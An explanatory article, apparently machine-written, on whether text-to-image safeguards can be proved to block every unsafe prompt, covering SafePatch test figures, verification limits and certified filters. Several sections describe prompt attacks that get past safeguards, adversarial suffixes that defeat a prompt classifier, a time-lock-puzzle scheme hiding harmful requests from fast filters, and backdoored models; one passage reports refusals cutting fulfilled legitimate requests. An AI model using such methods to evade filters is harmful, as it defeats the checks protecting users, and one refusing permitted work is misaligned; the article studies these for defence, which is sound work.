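# Proof and testing in judging whether a text-to-image model blocks every unsafe prompt

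## Text-to-image models, their safeguards and the claim to be tested

A text-to-image model is a computer program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images from the internet, often with little moderation, so the models can also produce pornographic, gory or hateful pictures. Researchers call such output NSFW ("not safe for work"), a term that mainly covers sexual content but in many studies also includes violent, hateful or disturbing content. Developers add safeguards against this output and make claims about how well they work. Most of these claims rest on tests and some on proofs, but the wording does not always make clear which.

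Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, present SafePatch, a safety add-on for the open model Stable Diffusion. (A conference version, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2026), appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics.) They tested it with two published methods of prompt attack. A prompt attack is a prompt that someone chooses or searches for to get an unsafe picture despite the safeguards. They conclude that SafePatch "maintains robust safety guarantees under adversarial prompt manipulation". Yet their own table shows unsafe rates of 24% for violence and 6% for nudity under one of the two methods, Ring-A-Bell.

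Those are large improvements. In the same test, the unprotected model had unsafe rates of 96% and 81%, and the best competing safeguard on violence still had a rate of 70%. But the paper uses "guarantee" to describe good test results. It offers no theorem about what an attacker's prompt can or cannot do, and an unsafe rate of 24% is hard to reconcile with any ordinary sense of the word.

Elsewhere in the same paper, "guarantee" has its strict meaning. SafePatch connects to the base model through layers whose weights all start at zero, and Meng and colleagues write that these layers guarantee zero influence on the picture when training begins. This can be proved for every possible prompt, because zero times anything is zero. No similar proof supports the sentence about attacks.

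Under the second attack method, SneakyPrompt, the automatic classifiers gave SafePatch an unsafe rate of 9%. The researchers checked the pictures by eye and put the rate at 0%, and they explain that one classifier, Q16, tends to flag harmless pictures. They report no such check for Ring-A-Bell, so the 24% rate there may be too high by an unknown amount. They also write that SafePatch markedly outperforms its competitors under SneakyPrompt, although their table gives an older method, Safe Latent Diffusion, a rate of 3%.

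### From prompt to picture

Most published work on safeguards concerns latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains how these models work.

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network called the text encoder converts the tokens into an embedding, a sequence of number lists with one list per token. The encoder uses the other tokens to compute each list, so the meaning of one word spreads across the whole sequence. A safety method that removes only the offending word from the embedding can therefore leave enough of its meaning in neighbouring lists for the model to reconstruct the idea.

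The picture itself begins as random noise. The model draws a grid of random numbers, the latent seed, which stands for a picture in compressed form. A second network, usually of a type called a U-Net, estimates which part of the grid is noise, and a fixed rule uses that estimate to compute a slightly cleaner grid. This happens many times over. The prompt steers every step through an operation called cross-attention,

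softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V,

in which the model computes Q from the half-finished picture and K and V from the embedding, while d is a scaling constant. In effect each region of the picture receives a weighted mixture of information from the tokens, with the largest weights on the tokens that match it best. When the denoising ends, a decoder expands the compressed grid into pixels.

Because the starting noise is random, a prompt determines a probability distribution over pictures rather than a single picture. Zhang and colleagues write this as Pr(Y | X = x), the distribution of the picture Y given the prompt x. A prompt that gives ten harmless pictures may give an unsafe one on the eleventh try. A prompt therefore has a probability of yielding an unsafe picture, and whether it will yield one has a yes-or-no answer only when the seed and everything else are fixed.

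Commercial products may work differently. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as built into the company's general chat model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to specify whether the later Images 2.0 uses diffusion, some other approach or a hybrid. Outsiders who test such a product see the prompt they enter and the picture or refusal it returns.

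### Where the safeguards act

A prompt filter reads the prompt and rejects or rewrites it before the model makes a picture. An image checker inspects the finished picture and blocks it if it looks unsafe. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Responsible Diffusion*, that neither requires changing the model. Concept erasure acts between these two stages, changing the model, or the signals inside it, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept such as nudity.

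Erasure can happen at several points. Some methods retrain the model's weights. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, leave the weights alone and edit the embedding before denoising starts. Their method estimates how strongly the prompt contains the unwanted concept, as a number ρ between 0 and 1, and then computes

e′ = e − ρ(e_erase − e_neutral),

where e is the embedding of the user's prompt, e_erase that of the unwanted concept and e_neutral that of an empty prompt. When the concept is absent, ρ is near zero and the prompt passes almost unchanged. The denoising network can still bring the concept back out of habits it acquired in training, even from a cleaned embedding. For that reason the researchers add an optional loop, in which a detector examines the picture and, if it finds the concept, triggers a second and stronger edit.

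SafePatch acts later, during denoising, by adding a learned correction to the base model's noise estimate at each step. Its makers call it "external" because the base model's weights stay fixed, but we class it as concept erasure because it changes the signals inside the generation process.

A safeguard's position is a poor guide to its strength, which can also vary sharply by subject. Meng and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion's official image checker on I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts from real users in seven categories. The checker cut the unsafe rate from 23% to 8% for sexual content, but only from 32% to 28% for violence.

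Large products use several layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks each request first, a monitor that inspects the text and any uploaded images, and a final check of the finished picture by the same monitor. OpenAI tested all the layers together with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images. For the Sunburst version of the model, 1.09% of these prompts led to an unsafe picture that the safeguards would have let through. Among the prompts for sexual content, the safeguards blocked 89.1% and missed 0.52%, and only 10.4% led to a safe picture. Among those for hateful content, 87.7% led to a safe picture. Testing the image model without its outer layers would give very different numbers, above all for sexual content, so any claim has to state which layers were switched on.

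Small rates still matter at this scale. By the count in OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. If one in a million were unsafe, that would be 4,000 a week. (The 1.09% cannot go into this sum, since it describes prompts written to cause trouble and not ordinary traffic.)

### What a test measures

Every test assumes a threat model, a description of what attackers want, know and can access, and what resources they have. Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A black-box attacker sees only the finished pictures, a gray-box attacker also sees the intermediate results of denoising, and a white-box attacker has the model's parameters and code, as anyone does with an openly released model. For SafePatch, Meng and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send prompts to an online service.

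The threat model is one part of a scenario, which is one combination of test conditions, such as content category, type of attacker, language and model. Empirical coverage is the range of scenarios a test reached and how thoroughly it sampled each. SafePatch's Ring-A-Bell test covers violence and nudity, but not self-harm, hate, harassment, shocking material or illegal activity, all of which the same paper measures with ordinary prompts.

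A judge, either a person or a program, must then decide which pictures count as unsafe. SafePatch's main judge is a pair of programs, NudeNet for nudity and Q16 for a wider range of content, and a picture counts as unsafe if either flags it. The gap between 9% and 0% under SneakyPrompt came entirely from a change of judge.

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals for which the judge found at least one picture unsafe within the allowed number of attempts. If each picture for a given goal has a 6% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, an attacker succeeds 6% of the time with one attempt and about 46% of the time (1 − 0.94¹⁰) with ten. Two papers can therefore report very different success rates for the same safeguard just because they allowed different numbers of attempts.

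Some papers report removal rates instead, for which a higher number is better. Meng and colleagues report both a nudity removal rate of 94% and, in another table, an unsafe rate of 7% on I2P. A removal rate normally compares the protected model with the unprotected one, which is why the row for unprotected Stable Diffusion has no entry. A removal rate of 94% therefore does not mean an unsafe rate of 6%, even though the Ring-A-Bell figure for nudity happens to be 6%. If the unprotected model makes 200 nude pictures in 1,000, removing 94% of them leaves 12, an unsafe rate of 1.2%. If it makes 900, the same removal rate leaves 54, or 5.4%.

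A safeguard is complete if it stops every prompt that would otherwise produce an unsafe picture. Authors sometimes use the word for a much weaker property. Xiong and colleagues call an erasure complete when the expected presence of the erased concept in pictures made from one edited embedding is no higher than a chosen threshold. This definition covers only a single prompt and allows some failures. Read literally, their formula also counts a picture as a failure only if it contains every concept on the erasure list, so a picture with one of two forbidden concepts would pass.

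### Four strengths of claim

Claims about a safeguard come in four strengths, strongest first in the table below. The names are for convenience.

| Claim | Example sentence | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | "No prompt makes this system deliver a sexual picture." | A proof that covers every prompt and every starting noise |
| Bounded | "None of these 10,000 prompts, with any of these 50 seeds, yields a sexual picture." | A proof for the whole set or, if the set is small enough, a check of every case |
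| Population | "At most 1 in 1,000 prompts from last month's user log yields a violent picture." | A random sample from that log, a judge with known error rates and a statistical calculation |
| Test result | "The classifier flagged pictures from 12 of these 200 prompts." | A record of the prompts, settings, attempts, pictures and judgements |

The universal claim, that a particular model blocks every unsafe prompt, is a claim of completeness. A single unsafe picture refutes it, but safe pictures cannot establish it, however many there are, because there are far too many possible prompts to try. Zhang and colleagues make a related distinction between falsification, which looks for failures, and verification, which checks that a model meets a stated specification. Of the eight studies their 2024 survey lists on how well text-to-image models withstand small changes to the prompt, seven look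 for failures and one attempts verification. A search that finds no failures is some evidence of a model's strength, depending on how thorough the search was, but it is not verification.

A system that refuses every request trivially satisfies the universal claim, so the claim is interesting only for a model that remains useful. Safeguards can make a system less useful even when they refuse far fewer requests. When OpenAI added refusals by the chat model to its other safeguards in the tests for its 2025 addendum, the share of cases without unsafe output rose from 95.5% to 97.1%, but the share of legitimate requests fulfilled fell from 94.1% to 85.6%.

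The value of a bounded claim depends on the set it covers. The set may be a finite list, or it may be infinite, such as all changes to one embedding up to a fixed size. Zhang and colleagues describe this second form as binary robustness, the question of whether any harmful change exists within a given distance of an input. A proof of that kind can be sound and still not cover a prompt that an attacker later uses.

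A population claim allows some failures but sets an upper limit on their proportion, so individual failures do not refute it. It holds only for the source from which the sample came. The prompts in I2P come from real users, whereas those in NSFW-200, another benchmark in the SafePatch paper, came from ChatGPT, so a failure rate measured on one does not apply to the other. A low rate among ordinary users also does not limit an attacker's success, because an attacker searches for the rare prompts that work instead of drawing prompts at random. Confidence limits determine how large the sample must be to support the claimed upper limit.

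A test result is the weakest claim and the easiest to support, provided that its settings are reported with it. The SafePatch paper lists unprotected Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 24% unsafe on I2P in one table and at 14.82% in another, so naming the model and the benchmark is not enough to identify the rate. OpenAI appropriately limits its Images 2.5 findings to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and the configurations tested, and notes that the automatic labels may contain errors. With similar limits, the SafePatch claim would be that, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Ring-A-Bell prompts, the unsafe rate measured by automatic classifiers fell from 96% to 24% for violence and from 81% to 6% for nudity.

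## Why nobody can check or prove every prompt

To prove that no prompt makes a text-to-image model deliver an unsafe picture, a developer needs an exact definition of "unsafe", an argument that covers more prompts than anyone could try, and tools that can apply that argument to a very large neural network. Developers who rely on a prompt filter face another obstacle because, according to a theorem from cryptography, no fast filter can protect certain models. Some of these obstacles are weaker than they look.

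### Defining an unsafe picture

A proof about a program starts from a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do. The specification for a program that sorts numbers is easy to write. The output must contain the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. Nobody has an equally precise definition of "sexual picture". A drawing of a naked body may be pornography on one website and an anatomy lesson on another. A picture of an embrace may be harmless if the couple is invented and abusive if it shows two real people who never agreed to it, and nobody can tell which from the pixels alone. Companies also change their rules, and an existing proof does not cover the new ones.

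Researchers in machine vision met the same problem earlier. In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) argue that nobody can formally specify correct pedestrian recognition in a form that verification tools could analyse. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that writing a proper specification by hand is no easier than programming a solution to the recognition problem directly. Someone who could specify which grids of pixels show a pedestrian could therefore write the recognition program without training a network.

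The usual substitute is a score from a trained classifier. *SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026), a method that rewrites risky prompts, defines unsafety as a function U that assigns each picture a number between 0 and 1. Researchers can then state and prove theorems, but only about U. U takes only the picture as input, so it cannot express a rule that depends on who the picture shows or where it will appear. It also repeats the classifier's mistakes. For example, the classifier Q16 tends to flag harmless pictures and overlooks some kinds of harmful ones, so a model could violate the rule "Q16 never flags the output" without producing anything objectionable, or satisfy it while producing harmful pictures.

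Serrano and colleagues tried a different substitute and defined the pictures by how they were made. They studied a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking, and trained a second network to draw the camera's view from the car's distance and angle, so they knew the right answer for every picture it drew. A solver examined the two networks together over 400 small ranges of distance and angle. For each range, it either proved that every estimate was within 0.25 metres of the true distance, found a counterexample, or gave no answer.

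Each of these proofs covers infinitely many pictures, but only those drawn by one network, which had two hidden layers of 64 units and produced pictures of 16 by 16 pixels. Its pictures scored 0.823 for similarity to the originals, on an index where 1 means identical. A similar proof for an image checker would need a generator that draws, for example, bodies from an exact description of their clothing, and the proof would cover only that generator's pictures.

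Geng and colleagues built their specifications from a classifier's internal activity. Using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they recorded which units of a network were consistently on or off for each digit. They then proved that the network could not misclassify any input with the recorded pattern. These patterns covered up to 84% of the test images, whereas specifications built from small neighbourhoods of the training images covered none. One test image fitted the verified pattern for the digit 1 but was labelled 7, which Geng and colleagues take as a sign that labels can be imperfect. Labels for hateful or sexual pictures are more open to dispute than labels for handwritten digits.

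Proofs are still possible without a specification of what counts as an unsafe picture, but they have to be about a stand-in for unsafe pictures. Somebody then has to measure how well the stand-in matches them.

### Counting the prompts

The original Stable Diffusion uses a text encoder called CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Its published configuration has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens and room for 77 of them, and markers for the start and end of the text occupy two of the places. With 75 free positions, the number of possible token sequences is

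49,408⁷⁵ ≈ 10³⁵²,

since the logarithm of 49,408 is about 4.694, and 75 times that is 352. Shorter prompts add almost nothing to the total. The figure is somewhat too high for typed text, because the rules by which CLIP cuts up words never produce certain sequences. A more cautious count barely helps, though: 1,000 common words, each a single token, can fill 75 positions in 10²²⁵ ways. Most of the results are gibberish, but a claim about every prompt covers gibberish too.

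People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. At that rate, generating one image for each of the 10³⁵² prompts would take about 5 × 10³⁴⁰ years. Software that uses a 32-bit number as its seed has about 4.3 billion possible starting points for each prompt, so checking every seed would multiply the work by that number.

This rules out checking case by case, but not proof. For example, mathematicians didn't have to try infinitely many numbers one at a time to prove that the square of a real number is never negative.

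### Easy guarantees and what they cost

A program that refuses every request or always returns a blank picture is trivially safe, and its source code proves it. A program that accepts only an approved list of prompts is slightly more useful. Suppose the list holds 10,000 prompts with 50 fixed seeds each. Reviewers can look at all 500,000 pictures, delete the bad ones and store the rest, and a few lines of code can refuse every other request. This guarantee covers every possible prompt, as far as the reviewers' judgement is sound, but the program can only return stored pictures.

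Another design accepts any prompt but delivers a picture only if an image checker scores it below a threshold. If nothing alters the file after the check, the developer can prove that no delivered picture scores above the threshold, for any prompt or seed. The proof requires no knowledge of the image model. Such a system can be quite useful, so a useful system can have a universal guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the checker's score, so the system can still deliver a harmful picture if the checker misjudges it.

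SPOT comes close to this design. A language model proposes safer rewrites of the prompt, the unmodified image model draws a picture from the chosen rewrite, and a second program that can interpret images scores the result. If the score exceeds the tolerance, the process starts again, up to a fixed number of attempts. When the attempts run out, SPOT returns the last picture anyway, so it can't guarantee even that the score is within the tolerance. Returning a blank picture instead would restore that guarantee, but would leave some requests unanswered.

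Lee and colleagues prove a theorem about this price. Let G* be the original model and G the model with its safeguard. For a prompt c, let u(G | c) be the average unsafety score of the pictures that G produces. The theorem compares the two models by total variation, written TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of pictures. It is 0 if the models behave identically on the prompt and 1 if their outputs never overlap. Then

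u(G | c) ≥ u(G* | c) − TV(G(· | c), G*(· | c)).

If the score is yes or no, u is the probability of the set of unsafe pictures, and by definition the models' probabilities for any set differ by at most TV. If the score is graded, its average u equals the probability that the score exceeds a level t, averaged over all t from 0 to 1. Each of those probabilities differs between the models by at most TV, so u does too.

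Suppose the original model gives an unsafe picture 30% of the time for some prompt, and the developer wants to reduce that to 1%. The total variation distance (TV) between the old and new models' outputs must then be at least 0.29. This means that no matter how the old outputs are paired with the new ones, at least 29 pairs in 100 will differ on average. If the safety score is yes-or-no, a safeguard can achieve exactly this minimum by replacing just enough of the unsafe pictures with safe ones. A program that always returns a blank picture has an unsafety of zero, but its TV from any model that never draws blanks is 1, the maximum.

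Under the theorem, which Lee and colleagues call "intentionally elementary", an ideal safeguard would alter only risky prompts, because a prompt whose average score already meets the target needs no change. Claiming that a model blocks every unsafe prompt means setting the target at zero, so every prompt with any chance of producing an unsafe picture has to change. Nobody has a list of those prompts. Lee and colleagues describe exact projection, which replaces each risky prompt with its nearest safe neighbour, as infeasible because whether a prompt is safe depends on the average risk over all the pictures the model might produce from it.

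Their measurements fit the theorem. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the I2P prompts, SPOT cut the average score for inappropriate content from 0.36 to 0.06. If those averages are accurate, the pictures for these prompts must have differed from the original model's by at least 0.30 on average. On ordinary captions, a standard measure of how well the picture matches the prompt fell only from 33.42 to 33.36.

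### What verification tools can handle

A proof about the image model itself has to follow a whole set of inputs through its network. Verification tools do this by computing bounds on what each layer can produce. These bounds can be correct but too loose to be useful. For example, a toy network that computes relu(x) − relu(x), where relu(x) equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, always outputs 0. If x ranges from −1 to 1, a tool that tracks only ranges will bound each term between 0 and 1, and so bound the difference between −1 and 1.

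If the tool splits the range at zero, each relu is a straight line on either side, so the lines cancel and the answer is exact. Researchers call this splitting branch and bound. In the worst case, every unit that might be on or off doubles the number of cases, so 50 such units can mean 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵. Verification researchers call a tool "complete" if it always reaches a yes or a no given enough time. This kind of completeness is unrelated to whether a safeguard stops every unsafe prompt.

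Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, applied such methods to diffusion models that plan routes instead of drawing pictures. This removes the specification problem, because "keep away from the walls" can be written as an inequality between coordinates. The verification was not exact, because the tool they used computes safe outer bounds. It may fail to certify a set of routes that is safe, but it should never certify an unsafe one.

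Giacomarra and colleagues had to shrink their models drastically to verify them. The longest routes for which they certified a diffusion model had 17 points in a plane, or about 34 numbers. Denoising took six steps, and the only randomness left was in the starting noise. One verification pass took around 120 minutes, compared with two minutes for a generative adversarial network, an older type of generator. The diffusion version could not handle a three-dimensional problem in which a drone flies between buildings. By comparison, Stable Diffusion 1.4 starts from a grid of 16,384 numbers for a standard picture and commonly runs for 50 steps. Faster computers would do little to close the gap, because Giacomarra and colleagues report that verification time for diffusion models grows exponentially with the complexity of the model and the size of its starting noise.

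The successes were also partial by design, since Giacomarra and colleagues certified only some of what a model could produce. They looked for small boxes in the space of starting noise, proved that every point in a box led to an acceptable route, and then had the model draw its noise only from those boxes. This is reasonable for a route planner, but it does not help with a model that draws its noise freely. The search began with boxes extending 0.01 in each direction from a chosen point. In 34 dimensions, a box of that size holds at most about 10⁻⁷¹ of the original noise distribution, and one 50 times as wide would still hold no more than about 10⁻¹⁴. Each certificate also covered only one fixed starting position, which is analogous to a single prompt.

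Verification tools can now handle more types of network. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still call neural network verification an open problem, but that year's winning tool could process transformers, the type of network used in CLIP's text encoder. A network's size is therefore a more serious barrier to verification than its type. The best tools still combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

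The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof whenever it reports that no counterexample exists. For now, accepting a "verified" verdict partly means trusting the tool's code. The 2025 scoring rules penalised wrong verdicts heavily, awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for an incorrect one.

Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) present *NNV3*, a new version of one of the competing tools. They list neither transformers nor diffusion models among the network types it supports. In one demonstration, they took a digit classifier with five hidden layers, allowed small errors in the weights of one layer, and checked whether the classifier would still read each of 100 images correctly. The tool certified 69 of them, compared with 13 for an earlier method, and left the other 31 undecided. For networks too large to analyze exactly, NNV3 can sample inputs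 and give a probabilistic guarantee instead of a certain one.

For text-to-image models specifically, Zhang and colleagues found very little. The lone verification attempt among their robustness studies is also the only one they identify for any property, fairness, security and privacy included, in a survey of 98 papers that extends to work from 2025. That attempt, a framework called ProTIP, estimates the robustness of a prompt x as

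R(x, γ) = Σ Pr(x′) · I(x′),

where the sum runs over variants x′ within a distance γ of x, Pr(x′) is the chance that a random change produces that variant, and I(x′) is 1 if the variant leaves the distribution of pictures unchanged and 0 otherwise.

This formula doesn't define "unsafe", which makes it workable but also means that a high value is no evidence of safety. A model that returns the same pornographic pictures for a prompt and every small variant of it would get a perfect score, as would the program that always returns a blank. Zhang and colleagues blame the shortage of verification work largely on the difficulty of writing specifications, so the tools' limits explain only part of it.

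### Whether a fast prompt filter can work at all

Instead of verifying the image model, a developer might try to filter out every unsafe prompt before it reaches the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that no fast filter can do this for some language models. In their setting, a generator G writes varied, harmless prompts, and the filter must accept these with high probability, which rules out a filter that rejects everything. Developers may query the model while training the filter, but the filter must run much faster than the model when in use.

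The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages into the future. The puzzle's maker chooses two large prime numbers p and q, and publishes their product n along with a number r. The solution is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

the remainder after dividing r^(2ᵗ) by n. A solver who does not know p and q has to square r, take the remainder, square again, and so on t times. No known method skips steps or speeds up the work much by sharing it among many processors. The maker has a shortcut, and can replace the huge exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

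With p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver starts from 2, squares ten times modulo 55, and gets 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 40, keeps the remainder 24, and finds that 2²⁴ also leaves 16 when divided by 55. The shortcut saves little work with numbers this small, but with primes hundreds of digits long and t in the billions, the solver may need hours while the maker needs a fraction of a second.

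Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request. The attacker encrypts the request with the puzzle's solution as the key, which produces a string of bits that looks random. A text generator such as G uses random bits to choose among possible next words, so the attacker gives it this string instead. The resulting prompt looks harmless and has almost the same statistics as any other prompt from G. The researchers construct a model M′ that recovers the bits from the words, takes the time to solve the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter with much less time cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot detect the request.

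The formal theorem has three parts. First, M′ responds to a hidden request almost exactly as an ordinary model M would respond to the same request made openly. Second, M′ and M behave identically on innocent prompts from G, except with small probability. Third, any filter that runs in time well below tᵋ, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1, can distinguish hidden requests from innocent prompts only with a small advantage δ, which shrinks as the puzzle's security parameter grows. A filter that accepts 99% of innocent prompts must therefore accept at least 99% − δ of the hidden harmful ones.

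All of this assumes that the repeated squaring has no fast alternative, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. A large quantum computer would break this type of puzzle. Other puzzles may resist quantum attacks, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their theorem extends to time-lock puzzles in general.

The theorem proves that a model with the awkward property exists, but not that Stable Diffusion or any other trained text-to-image model has it. Ball and colleagues grant that their model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts, once regarded as a theoretical edge case, that attackers used to steal over 60 million US dollars in 2016. That is a good reason to distrust a filter whose only support is that nobody has beaten it yet. It is not evidence that any particular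 image model contains a puzzle solver, and Ball and colleagues do not point to a trained model that does.

A prompt of 75 CLIP tokens is also too short to hold the hidden string when n has its usual size. Such a prompt can carry at most 75 × log₂ 49,408 ≈ 1,169 bits, and far fewer if it has to read like ordinary English. The number n alone usually has 2,048 bits, and the hidden string must also hold r and the encrypted request. But a smaller n might be enough to defeat a filter that has only a fraction of a second to run, so the length limit doesn't prove safety. Products that build image generation into a chat model, as OpenAI's does, accept much longer inputs and come closer to the theorem's setting.

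The assumption about speed is weaker for pictures than for text. Ball and colleagues defend it by arguing that if a trusted filter were as capable as the language model, developers could use the filter instead. But a language model that reads prompts cannot replace an image model. A developer may therefore reasonably put a large, slow language model in front of a smaller image model, and then the theorem about time-lock puzzles does not apply.

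Two other theorems in the paper cover filters with much more computing time, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key. In the other, the model holds a private key and the attacker uses the matching public key. A developer who trained the model and controls its code has little reason to expect such cooperation. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger has more reason to, and Zhang and colleagues list nine studies of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a text-to-image model and later triggered through the prompt. Ball and colleagues also extend their result to filters that rewrite prompts, but only for edits that a suitable text watermark would survive. A filter that rephrased the whole prompt might well destroy the hidden bits.

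The main theorem rules out a method of building fast prompt filters that works for every model while treating the model as a black box. A proof that a particular filter is complete would have to use some fact about the specific model behind it.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that inspect the output, including filters slower than the model. Their proof defines harm using an imagined oracle, which solves a puzzle hidden in the output and labels the output harmful on that basis. They concede that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Nudity and gore are harmful largely because people recognise them at once, so the theorem has little bearing on an image checker that looks for them, although real checkers still make ordinary errors. The theorem also has little bearing on the picture of two real people who never consented to it, because the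 checker lacks information about the people that more computing time would not supply.

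## Guarantees that hold for a limited set of prompts

Researchers can prove much more about a safeguard once they limit the inputs. For example, they might consider only known harmful requests with a few words added, only random typos, or only harmless prompts from a single source. Most of the methods come from work on language models and image classifiers, but two, ProTIP and a recent use of conformal calibration, deal directly with text-to-image models.

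### Deleting words and checking the rest

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check to protect language models from attackers who add text to a harmful request. The added text can change how an ordinary prompt filter classifies the request. The researchers trained a small text classifier, DistilBERT, that flagged all 120 harmful requests in its test set. An automated search with full access to the classifier then reduced its detection rate to zero by adding only 12 tokens to each request.

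In its simplest form, erase-and-check runs the same filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

To prove the guarantee, suppose the filter flags a request P and an attacker appends at most d tokens to it. Deleting those tokens gives back P, so P is among the versions the filter checks, and the filter flags it.

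It makes no difference which tokens the attacker adds or how the attacker found them. Some filters give random answers, so the general theorem uses probabilities. For harmful requests P from any fixed collection, and any added text α of at most d tokens,

average Pr[erase-and-check rejects P + α] ≥ average Pr[the filter flags P].

The right-hand side, the certified accuracy, is the filter's accuracy on unaltered requests, so it can be measured without running an attack. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, it was 92% on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests to language models. With DistilBERT, it was 100% on the 120 requests held back from training. The theorem gives no protection against the 8% of requests that Llama 2 misses, since they pass the filter even without an attack.

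The certified accuracy is the same for every d, but a larger d takes more time. If the attacker may insert one block of tokens anywhere, the method has to delete each block of up to d tokens in turn, which produces roughly n × d versions of a prompt with n tokens. If the attacker may scatter the tokens, it has to do the same for every subset of up to d tokens. On one data-centre graphics processor, DistilBERT took 0.30 seconds per prompt to cover blocks of up to 30 tokens. For scattered tokens, it took 0.32 seconds to cover two, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six.

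Those prompts were short, averaging about 14 tokens. A prompt of 20 tokens has 60,460 versions with up to six tokens missing. A prompt of 75 tokens, the most that the original Stable Diffusion accepts, has about 220 million.

Checking each extra version also raises the chance of a false alarm. For example, removing the word "without" from a request for a hospital scene without blood makes it look more suspicious. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by training DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts, after which it correctly labelled at least 98% of safe test prompts. However, ChatGPT wrote those prompts, and the published examples are clearly harmless questions about topics such as solar energy and Halloween.

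A faster variant checks only a random sample of the versions. When it checked 30% of them, it caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each. It gives no guarantee, because the sample may leave out the one version that equals P.

The theorem covers only attacks that add tokens to a request. Suppose the filter flags a request made of tokens A, B and C, and the attacker sends A, X, C instead. Deletions can produce AX, AC, XC and the single tokens, but never ABC. The filter may still flag one of those fragments, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself for future work. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) likewise conclude in *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit of defences for language models, that the certificate is void for reworded requests, because no deletion recovers a plainly harmful prompt from them.

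A text-to-image service produces no picture for a rejected prompt, so a guarantee that the filter rejects certain prompts also guarantees that those prompts produce no unsafe pictures. It does not help with a prompt that reads innocently but still leads to an unsafe picture. Most scenes can also be described in many ways, so an attacker can easily find wording outside the covered set.

### Voting over noisy copies

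Randomised smoothing came from research on image classifiers. The software makes many randomly altered copies of an input, classifies each one and returns the majority label. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that a small change to an input can completely change a classifier's output, but can only slightly shift the distribution of the altered copies. The share of copies that receive each label therefore also shifts only slightly. Any change smaller than the certified radius provably leaves the majority label the same.

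Text needs its own kind of noise, because nobody can make a word slightly larger. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide tokens at random. Of the N tokens in the user's text, they leave k visible and have a language model judge whether the request is harmful, then repeat this with other random selections. Suppose an attacker replaces R of the tokens. The probability that a random selection contains none of the replacements is

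P₀ = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Selections without a replacement are the same before and after the attack, so their votes cannot change. The rest make up a share 1 − P₀ of all selections, and in the worst case all of their votes change. If the winning label had a share p of the votes, it therefore keeps at least p − (1 − P₀). It still has a majority if

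p > 3/2 − P₀.

If a prompt has 20 tokens and five are left visible, the label needs more than 75% of the votes to be certified against one replaced token, and about 95% to be certified against two. Even a unanimous vote cannot certify it against three. With ten tokens visible, no vote can certify it against even one. A useful certificate therefore requires a classifier that can judge a prompt from a small part of it, which is why Cheng and colleagues train their model on partly hidden prompts.

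Cheng and colleagues print a looser criterion, which with two labels amounts to p > 1 − P₀. In the 20-token example, it would let a 99% vote certify ten replacements, where the argument above allows two. A three-token prompt shows that the looser criterion is wrong. If one token is left visible at a time, and the classifier labels two of the tokens harmful and one safe, then p is 2/3. For one replacement P₀ is also 2/3, so the printed criterion certifies the label "harmful" against one replacement. But if the attacker replaces one harmful token with a safe one, "safe" wins by two votes to one.

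Radii computed from that criterion are therefore unreliable. The error does not affect the paper's test result, in which the success rate of one type of automated attack on Llama 3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

Software cannot try every selection, so it takes a random sample and computes a lower confidence limit for p, typically at 99.9% confidence. If the limit is not above one half, the method abstains. Because of the sampling, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong even when the formula is right. Developers must also decide whether to refuse a request when the method abstains.

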